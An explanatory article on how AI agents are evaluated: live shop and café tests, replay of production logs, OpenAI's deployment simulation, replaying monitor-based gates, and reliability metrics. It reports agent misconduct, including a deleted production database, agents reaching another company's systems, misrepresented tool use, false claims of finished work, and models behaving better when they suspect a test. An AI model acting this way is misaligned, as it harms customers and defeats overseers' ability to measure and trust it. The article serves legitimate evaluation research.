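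Tests of AI agents running small shops mainly measured profit, but also counted sales, discounts and refunds. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December its shops in San Francisco, New York and London had largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

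It is hard to say why the business became profitable, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions while the shops were running. Anthropic thinks that making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a lot. But the customers also behaved differently, because Anthropic's staff got bored of talking the agent into bad deals after some months. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of this second agent.

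The real shops were most useful for revealing problems that nobody had thought to simulate. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A test designer could easily include any of these cases now, but probably would not have thought of the onion contract beforehand.

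The customers, though, worked at technology companies and tried to trick the agents several times a day, and Andon Labs accepts that this made the tests somewhat less realistic. In 2026 it moved on to businesses open to the public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that an agent called Luna had received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

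Another agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported the following month that Mona had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and hiring competently. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Andon Labs says Mona placed the needless orders because earlier purchases had dropped out of the text the model can read at once.

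Seven months after opening, the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 12 November 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

These losses are weaker evidence about the agent than they look. Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with ten people doing the same job, but nobody ran a second café on the same street with a human manager and the same budget. New cafés often lose money, and this one may be in a bad location. The gloves are better evidence, since any manager would know that a handful of staff can't use them.

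### Conditions for an acceptable live test

A live test can affect people who have nothing to do with the research. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone first had to remind the agent of the attendance policy it had written. The dismissal may well have been fair, but the worker still lost a job because of an experiment. Andon Labs limits the harm by formally employing the workers itself and guaranteeing their pay, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

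Suppose the cloud-operations company wants to try its agent on real disk-cleanup tickets. It should meet at least five conditions first:

- The people affected should agree. The company could offer a discount to customers who volunteer their accounts. The university consented to the ARTEMIS study, whereas some of the websites in ClawBench run defences meant to keep automated visitors out, which is hard to read as consent.
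- The agent's permissions should reach no further than the test. Its token should work only on the volunteers' volumes, and staff should search for other tokens it might find. Anthropic's shopkeeper had no means of paying, so it had to ask a person before buying anything.
- Its actions should be reversible. The company could copy every volume beforehand and hold deletions for 48 hours, as Railway now does. It would still record a harmful event whenever a deletion would have been permanent under the normal rules.
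- A person should be able to stop it. Watching works against a series of mistakes, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which disappeared after one request. Single destructive actions need approval before they take effect. At Andon Labs, human review stopped an agent from emailing MIT to ask about licensing its algorithms for a vending-machine business.
- The company should have a plan for harm to outsiders, including whom to call, who restores the data and who pays. In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident that Fatimah (2026) covered in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, so even a test that isn't supposed to touch another company needs such a plan.

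These safeguards make the test less realistic. An agent whose access token has limited permissions and whose deletions need a person's approval is safer than the one the company plans to deploy, so good results apply only to the safer setup.

### What realism costs

Live tests are difficult to repeat. Websites change their layouts and run their own experiments, so an agent that fails one day might have passed the day before. The university repaired the weaknesses that Lin and colleagues' testers found, so nobody can repeat the same test on the same network.

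The right answer is also less certain than in a replica. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the university network had. Only one or two participants found most of the known ones, which suggests that plenty remained, so there is no way to work out what share ARTEMIS caught. ClawBench takes one person's run as its reference, and that can mislead the judge. In one task the instruction asked for a 20-piece portion of chicken nuggets. The judge marked an agent down for choosing exactly that, because the person had ordered two portions of ten. (The agent also failed to complete the checkout.)

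Live tests also have to stop after a few failures. The cloud company should end its test the first time the agent destroys a volume, so it would never collect enough cases to estimate how often the agent destroys data or to compare two versions of the agent.

For that reason, the company would do better to use a live test to find out what its replica is missing. If the test reveals a token the company had forgotten, engineers can add a similar one to the replica. Lin and colleagues similarly plan to use working copies of their test environment for longer, repeatable evaluations.

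## Replaying production records

A company that has already deployed an agent has logs, which hold far more cases than a live test and don't change between runs. In a replay, evaluators feed those recorded inputs to a new model or rule and see what it would have done. The cloud-operations company could run a new version of its agent on last year's 52,000 tickets and count how often it tries to delete a volume that the old version kept. This would test the new version on real tickets without harming the customers who sent them.

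In a shadow run, the new agent receives each ticket as it arrives, while the existing agent or an employee does the work. The harness records the new agent's proposed actions without executing them. The new agent can inspect the current system, including any credentials the company has forgotten. But a shadow run takes as long as the work does, so 52,000 tickets would take a year. The harness must also recognise every action that could change something, which was impractical on the live websites in ClawBench.

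Neither method can show what would follow if the new agent acted differently from the old one. Suppose the old agent handled a full-disk ticket by listing the volumes and then enlarging one. The new agent also lists the volumes, but then asks to delete one. The log contains the system's response to the listing but not to a deletion, so a replay can't show what error message would have come back, what the agent would have tried next or whether a customer would have lost data. In a shadow run, the proposed deletion has no effect, and the live agent enlarges the disk in the meantime. When the shadow agent next checks the system, the disk is no longer full.

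Sometimes the missing continuation doesn't matter. For the PocketOS deletion, a replay up to the credential error would have been enough if it then showed the agent sending the deletion request. The log would have needed to include the file with the stray token, and the evaluators would have needed to know what the volume held.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI largely avoids the difficulty by replaying only one response per conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

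1. The evaluators take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The evaluators fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour they want to track. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast for that kind.
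5. After release, the evaluators run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

Everything before the graded response really happened, so evaluators don't have to invent any history, but they can't see harm that takes several turns to develop. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts concerned chat, where one response can contain the whole failure.

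The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers excluded enterprise customers, developers using the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content, misstating what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

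For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The team did not look at the real results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome but not made wholly in advance. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

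### How good the forecasts were

It is easiest to forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three model changes, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test couldn't rank them. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

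OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough for many release decisions.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the registered measure was slightly worse. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes "no change" hard to beat. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases, though nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much. The case for the method depends on these larger changes, because developers most need to know about jumps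 they would otherwise miss.

The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any difference had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been a factor of about 2.5. The cloud company could easily run the same check by replaying its current agent on that agent's own tickets. If the replayed agent attempts far fewer deletions than the real one did, the company shouldn't trust a forecast for the next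 version.

The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit of replayed GPT-5 conversations would have caught it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Replaying records can't reliably measure rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about once in 200,000 messages. The cloud company has much less data, with only 52,000 tickets. If its agent destroyed customer data once in a million tickets, a perfectly faithful replay of all 52,000 would have about a 5% chance of showing it.

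### Replaying agents with simulated tools

An agent's trajectory can contain hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, services and networks that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live versions could cause the harm that the evaluators want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and replayed the final turn of each with GPT-5.5. The simulator, also GPT-5.4, had four aids:

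- the original trajectory, so that an identical call could get an identical answer and a failed connection could fail again;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that didn't need outside services;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers checked the simulation in two ways. First, they showed another GPT-5.4-based model a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Second, they replayed GPT-5.4's trajectories with GPT-5.4 and compared its rates of misbehaviour with those in the original record. The rates agreed "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. The paper also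 gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but doesn't compare them with what GPT-5.5 did after release.

These are good results for coding work, but a simulated tool response can be convincing and wrong. Suppose the replayed cloud agent checks when a volume was last used, which the original agent never did. The agent may reasonably delete the volume if the simulator generates a date two years ago, but will leave it alone if the date is yesterday. Both dates look realistic, and the measured rate of harmful deletions depends on which one the simulator generates. Read-only access to the real storage records would help if they go back far enough.

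Outside evaluators usually have no production logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public set of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic, and the replays identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to spot large differences between chatbots. The cloud company would learn almost nothing from it, because it contains no agent work.

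### When a model suspects a test

Another advantage of replay over purpose-built tests is that its inputs come from real work and look like it. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in several ways. They gave complete trajectories to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor look for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the work.

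| Source of the trajectories | Labelled a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 76% |

The first measure shows how easily the copy recognises a test when asked, and the copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the working model noticed anything. The metagaming figures come closer to showing that, and they vary a lot between tests that are equally easy to recognise.

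GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and newer models are more suspicious that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that the model considered this possibility in 96% of episodes. The institute published its findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The 96% can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-5.2, because a model can consider the possibility without concluding that it is true.

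Awareness distorts a measured rate only if the model behaves differently because of it. In that case:

**Measured rate = a × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)**

Here *a* is the share of test episodes in which the model is suspicious. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example of how far apart the two rates can be. In one test, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the model was told, in a line at the start of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

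Suppose the cloud agent cut corners at those two rates, 7% when it suspected a test and 34% when it didn't, and suspected a test in 90% of episodes. The company would measure 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or 9.7%. If the agent suspected nothing in production, the true rate there would be 34%. Running ten times as many episodes would make the 9.7% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 34%. The test could also overstate the production rate if a model becomes more careless when it thinks nothing is at stake.

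Developers publish more about how often models are aware of being evaluated than about how that awareness changes their behavior. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's internal sense of being tested had shaped a choice. Anthropic's report gave no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the measured rates for the effect of awareness.

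Replayed traffic may not fool a newer model either. The model may notice the replay if a ticket is from last March but the date tool returns December. The cloud company should repeat the comparison with its own agent by mixing replayed trajectories with real ones and asking the model to tell them apart.

### Replaying a change to the rules

Often the company wants to change a rule and keep the model. It might have a monitor that scores each tool call for risk and want to add a gate that blocks high scores. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much of such a change's effect existing logs can establish. They go through each logged episode until the first step at which the old and new rules differ, and sort it into one of three cases:

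- **It agrees.** The new rule would have done the same at every step, so the logged outcome stands.
- **It stops.** The new rule would have ended the episode. Any harm before that point still counts. For what follows, the company has to declare a value in advance, for example that the task failed and no more harm occurred.
- **It continues.** The new rule would have changed something and the agent would have carried on. The log doesn't cover this, so evaluators need similar logged cases, new runs or a range of possible outcomes.

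Their toy example is a four-step episode, logged under a rule that let every call run. The monitor's scores were 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that blocks scores above 0.98 would never have acted, so the log matches what would have happened under that gate. A gate set at 0.94 would have blocked the third call.

If that gate ends the episode, it would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second, so a log that records only "harm occurred" can't show whether the gate would have prevented it. If the gate instead refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the agent sees a refusal that appears in no log, and it might give up, find a safe method or find a worse one.

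The declared value for a stop is an assumption that can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues replayed 1,000 episodes and estimated a harm rate of 3.9% under a stopping gate. The gate stopped 372 of those episodes before any harm occurred. If 16% of them had gone on to cause harm after the stop, the overall rate would have been about 10%. This is a concern for the cloud agent because stopping it halfway through moving a customer's records between volumes could lose the records.

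### Rerunning only what the log leaves open

The main experiment tests two retry gates. Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes of a command-line agent in a sandbox, with no gate active. The agent used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones. They defined harm as breaking a declared policy. During logging, the harness saved a copy of the sandbox before every step that had a high monitor score.

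The researchers would approve a gate if, at 95% confidence, harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. For each gate, they took the episodes it would have interrupted, restored the sandbox to the point where the gate would first have blocked a call, refused that call and let the agent continue. They froze the resulting predictions before looking at live runs with the real gates.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 (stricter) |
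|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate acts | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from reruns and from live runs | Refuse | Approve |

The uncertainty in gate 2's harm rate comes from the 2,837 episodes, out of 7,200, in which the gate would have acted before the last step. The records don't show what would have happened next in those episodes. In 4,271 others the gate would never have acted, and 387 of these were harmful. In the remaining 92 it would have acted only at the last step, when the agent had no moves left, and 23 of these were already harmful. If all 2,837 uncertain episodes had ended in harm, the rate would be (387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200, or 45.1%. In fact, 730 of them ended in harm when rerun, which gives (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

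Shortcuts did worse. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode gives an estimate of 24.4% for gate 1's harm, just under the limit. Anyone relying on that estimate would have approved a gate that failed in the live runs.

The reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably, a size Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards. This comparison leaves out the calls that produced the log. With those included, replay takes about twice as many calls as the live test. Leaving them out is fair for a company whose agent is already working, because the log is a by-product of that work. The saved states are not a by-product, and they need a lot of storage. They took up 441 gigabytes for a small sandbox, although 173 would have been enough with better planning, and a copy of a production database is far larger.

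In this experiment and two smaller ones, live harm was always 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. An error that small hardly matters when the limit is 25%, but the cloud company's limit for destroyed data is close to zero, and 0.8 points is 80 times a rate of one in 10,000. Reruns of this kind can help the company choose between gates, but they can't show that a gate makes such losses rare enough.

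### What the log must record

A company has to decide what to record before it knows which change it will want to assess. Zhao and colleagues identify the fields that replaying a stopping gate needs:

| Field | What it is for | When the company can omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor score of each call | Finding the step at which a new gate would act | The monitor gives the same score when rerun |
| Harm at each step | Telling whether harm came before the stop | A fixed checker can reconstruct it from the calls |
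| Cost at each step | Counting what the agent spent before the stop | Another field supplies it |
| Inputs, random seeds and the way the model was served | Rerunning the agent exactly | The change depends only on logged fields |

Knowing when harm occurred made the biggest difference. With that information, 300 episodes were enough to certify, at 95% confidence, that a stopping gate kept harm to 6.4% or less. Without it, the evaluators had to assume that all harm in the stopped episodes came before the stop, which raised the upper bound to 15.9%. In a second log of 1,000 episodes, the bound rose from 5.1% to 11.1%. Collecting more episodes doesn't solve this if their records also omit the timing.

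Researchers can sometimes work out afterward when harm occurred. In a simulated airline booking system, they did this for all 1,200 episodes because the agent's calls fully determined the state of the database. This is harder with real storage, where whether a deletion destroyed a customer's only copy depends on which backups existed at that minute. The cloud company should therefore record a volume's backup status with every deletion.

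It also helps to collect the log under the loosest safe rule. Evaluators can use a log made with no gate to find out what a strict gate would have stopped, but they can't tell what a looser gate would have let through if the log was made with a strict one.

### When the past stops being a guide

Replay assumes that nothing changes except what is being studied. Users are the most likely to break this assumption. Customers who hear that the new cloud agent can migrate databases will start asking it to, but last year's tickets contain no such requests. Even without a new model, a system's behaviour drifts as people use it differently. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single deployed model than between successive models, though changes to OpenAI's system prompts may explain part of this. They suggest sampling the most recent traffic.

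Tools change as well. A replay that used the old outcomes would overstate the harm after a change like Railway's 48-hour undo and understate it after a cut in backup retention. Replacing the model is an even bigger change. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them in full, so the log alone wasn't enough to determine the outcome of any episode with the new model. OpenAI's method therefore has to generate and grade new responses instead of reusing the old outcomes.

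Agents are harder to evaluate when several of them share a system's state. Zhao and colleagues had one agent work for a few steps and a second take over its workspace. The second agent caused harm in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% of episodes when it was tested from a clean start and about 11.8% when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. Both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of relays, about four times the rate expected if their failures were independent. If the cloud company runs one agent for backups and another for deletions, replaying their logs separately could badly underestimate how often a missing backup and a wrong deletion coincide.

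An agent that knows about the change may also act differently before the new rule takes effect. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned a stopping gate in the agent's prompt, the share of episodes the gate ended was 7 percentage points higher than with an identical gate the agent hadn't been told about. Replay from the old logs predicted the unannounced gate's effect well but underestimated the announced gate's effect. To avoid this problem, the cloud company could leave a new gate out of the prompt, but an agent that can read the company's documentation or its own past refusals may still learn of it.

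## Average success and reliability

Most of the results so far are averages over many tasks. If the cloud-operations agent resolves 80% of its test tickets, the company still doesn't know whether it would resolve the same ticket again tomorrow. To find out, evaluators run each task several times and calculate two further numbers, both averaged over all the tasks:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.
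- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a company tests two versions of its agent, and each resolves 80% of tickets on average. One version is erratic and has an 80% chance of resolving any given ticket. The other is predictable and always resolves the same 80% of tickets but never the rest.

| | Erratic version | Predictable version |
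|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

The erratic version's pass^8, the probability that it succeeds on all eight attempts at a ticket, is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The predictable version's pass^8 is 80% because its eight attempts at a ticket all end the same way.

Both versions save the same amount of work. Each leaves about 200 of the 1,000 weekly tickets to staff, and each has a 17% chance of resolving eight randomly chosen tickets in a row. But the company can do more about the predictable version's failures, because it can find out which types of ticket fail, perhaps those involving database migrations, and send them straight to staff. With the erratic version, no type of ticket is safe to leave unchecked, although a second attempt will usually work.

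Real agents solve some tasks almost every time and others only sometimes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only 25%. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

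Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and an estimated pass^20 (the chance that all 20 runs succeed) of 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, averaged 51.7%. Its pass@20 (the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds) was 89.4%, but its pass^20 was only 10.9%.

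pass^k can also separate models that otherwise look alike. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks involving calls to web services. The models' pass@5 scores all fell between 85% and 92%, while their pass^5 scores ranged from 42% to 86%. For the strongest models, pass^5 was only 2 to 4 points below average success, so most of their failures recurred on the same tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini the difference was 26 points.

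### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

If *n* attempts at a task produce *c* successes, the usual estimates, as set out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) and *WRIT* (2026), are:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The pass^k estimate is therefore the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure.

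*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. The formula is right on average, and these swings largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. But for a single task, an estimate from ten runs is far too imprecise to support *AgentWorld*'s interpretation of the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

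### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can also pass a fixed test every time and then fail when a customer phrases the request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

| Dimension | What the evaluators do | What they measure |
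|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether the outcome, the actions and the cost stay the same |
| Robustness | Reword requests, change data formats or make tools fail | Success with the disturbance divided by success without it, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | How well its confidence matches the results |
| Safety | Have a model judge look for broken rules | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

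For a single task, consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. The erratic version of the cloud agent, at its true success rate, would score 0.36 on every ticket, and the predictable version would score 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues corrected an earlier formula that mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

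Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 90% of the tickets where it reports 90% confidence. But an agent that reports 80% on every ticket and resolves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help staff choose which tickets to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The overall predictability score reflects both parts. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

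The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If the cloud agent destroyed customer data on 1% of tickets and broke no other rules, it would score 0.99 while destroying data ten times a week. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other scores could hide rare disasters. The safety score can also hide them, since it is itself an average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts, which seems a better basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

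### Whether reliability has risen with capability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks involving web research and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded 24 other airline tasks that earlier researchers had found faulty.

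Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination did not improve much. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

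Rabanser and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't automatically become reliable. The scores they publish in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* suggest a milder conclusion. Across both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. Reliability also had less room to rise, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness. The discrimination scores are more worrying, because the most accurate agent scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Its confidence would be almost no use for deciding which tickets a person should check.

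In late November 2026 the tracker still covered only these 15 agents. Tests of newer models, including the one by Li and colleagues, mostly measure repeated success and not all four dimensions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares current models over five runs of each software task:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs earning full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 47 | 36 |
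| Tasks solved all five times | 9 | 15 |

The leading models are still inconsistent. Opus 5.5 solved 47 of these tasks at least once but only 9 every time. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check several attempts and keep a good one.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repeated runs with two kinds of disturbance. There are 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. A program checks the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat. Gupta tested two agents, ReAct and Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. Each ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and attempted every task twice under each combination of these conditions:

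- **Wording:** the original request, a light rewording with synonyms and different date formats, or a heavier one that adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through.
- **Tools:** normal operation, or faults in roughly 15% to 20% of calls. The faults include timeouts, incomplete responses, changed data formats and rate limits, where a service refuses a call because it has received too many.

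With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the heavier rewording lowered success from 96.9% to 88.1%, or from 5 failures in 160 episodes to 19. Tool faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. With both disturbances together, success fell to 84%.

In a separate experiment, Gupta introduced one type of fault at a time. Agents succeeded in 98.8% of episodes with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.8% with rate limits. The easiest and hardest faults differ by four episodes out of 80, so this ranking could easily be due to chance. Both models are also well out of date, so the results show that disturbances can matter, but not how much they would affect a current agent.

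Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models on more tasks and found that most handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording still caused problems for many.

For the cloud company, incomplete responses may be the most dangerous of these faults, even though they caused few failures in Gupta's test. If the agent asks which servers use a volume and receives only the first half of the list, it could conclude that no server uses the volume and delete it.

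### How success changes as tasks get longer

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and ran each one three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 episodes in all. With the simpler harness, average success was:

| Time a person would need | Average success |
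|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The decline varied widely between models and types of work. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93.9% on the shortest tasks to 82.8% on the longest, and Mistral Nemo fell from 53.5% to 8.1%. GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on the shortest tasks but only fourth on the longest. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed steps, the average software score still fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls. The second harness let agents save notes for later steps, which didn't improve any model's score on the longer tasks.

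Despite the paper's title, these figures are success rates for single attempts. They show that longer tasks are harder, but not that agents become less consistent on them. The harness also stopped an episode after a fixed number of steps or 120,000 input tokens (units of text), which may have cut off some long tasks that an agent would have finished.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than it would if every stretch of work carried an independent risk of failure, but eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than that assumption predicts. The calculation treats a long task as four short ones. Their example, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks. Its actual rate was only 22.2%. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, had a predicted rate of 78% and an actual rate of 82%.

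Wan and colleagues found a large gap in the other direction when they linked up to 20 subtasks into one workflow. After they excluded workflows that no model could pass, average success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on 20-part workflows. Multiplying the subtasks' success rates predicted only 41%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that handles the early parts of a workflow tends to handle the later parts too. The cloud company therefore shouldn't estimate its agent's success on a 20-step migration by multiplying 20 separate test scores.

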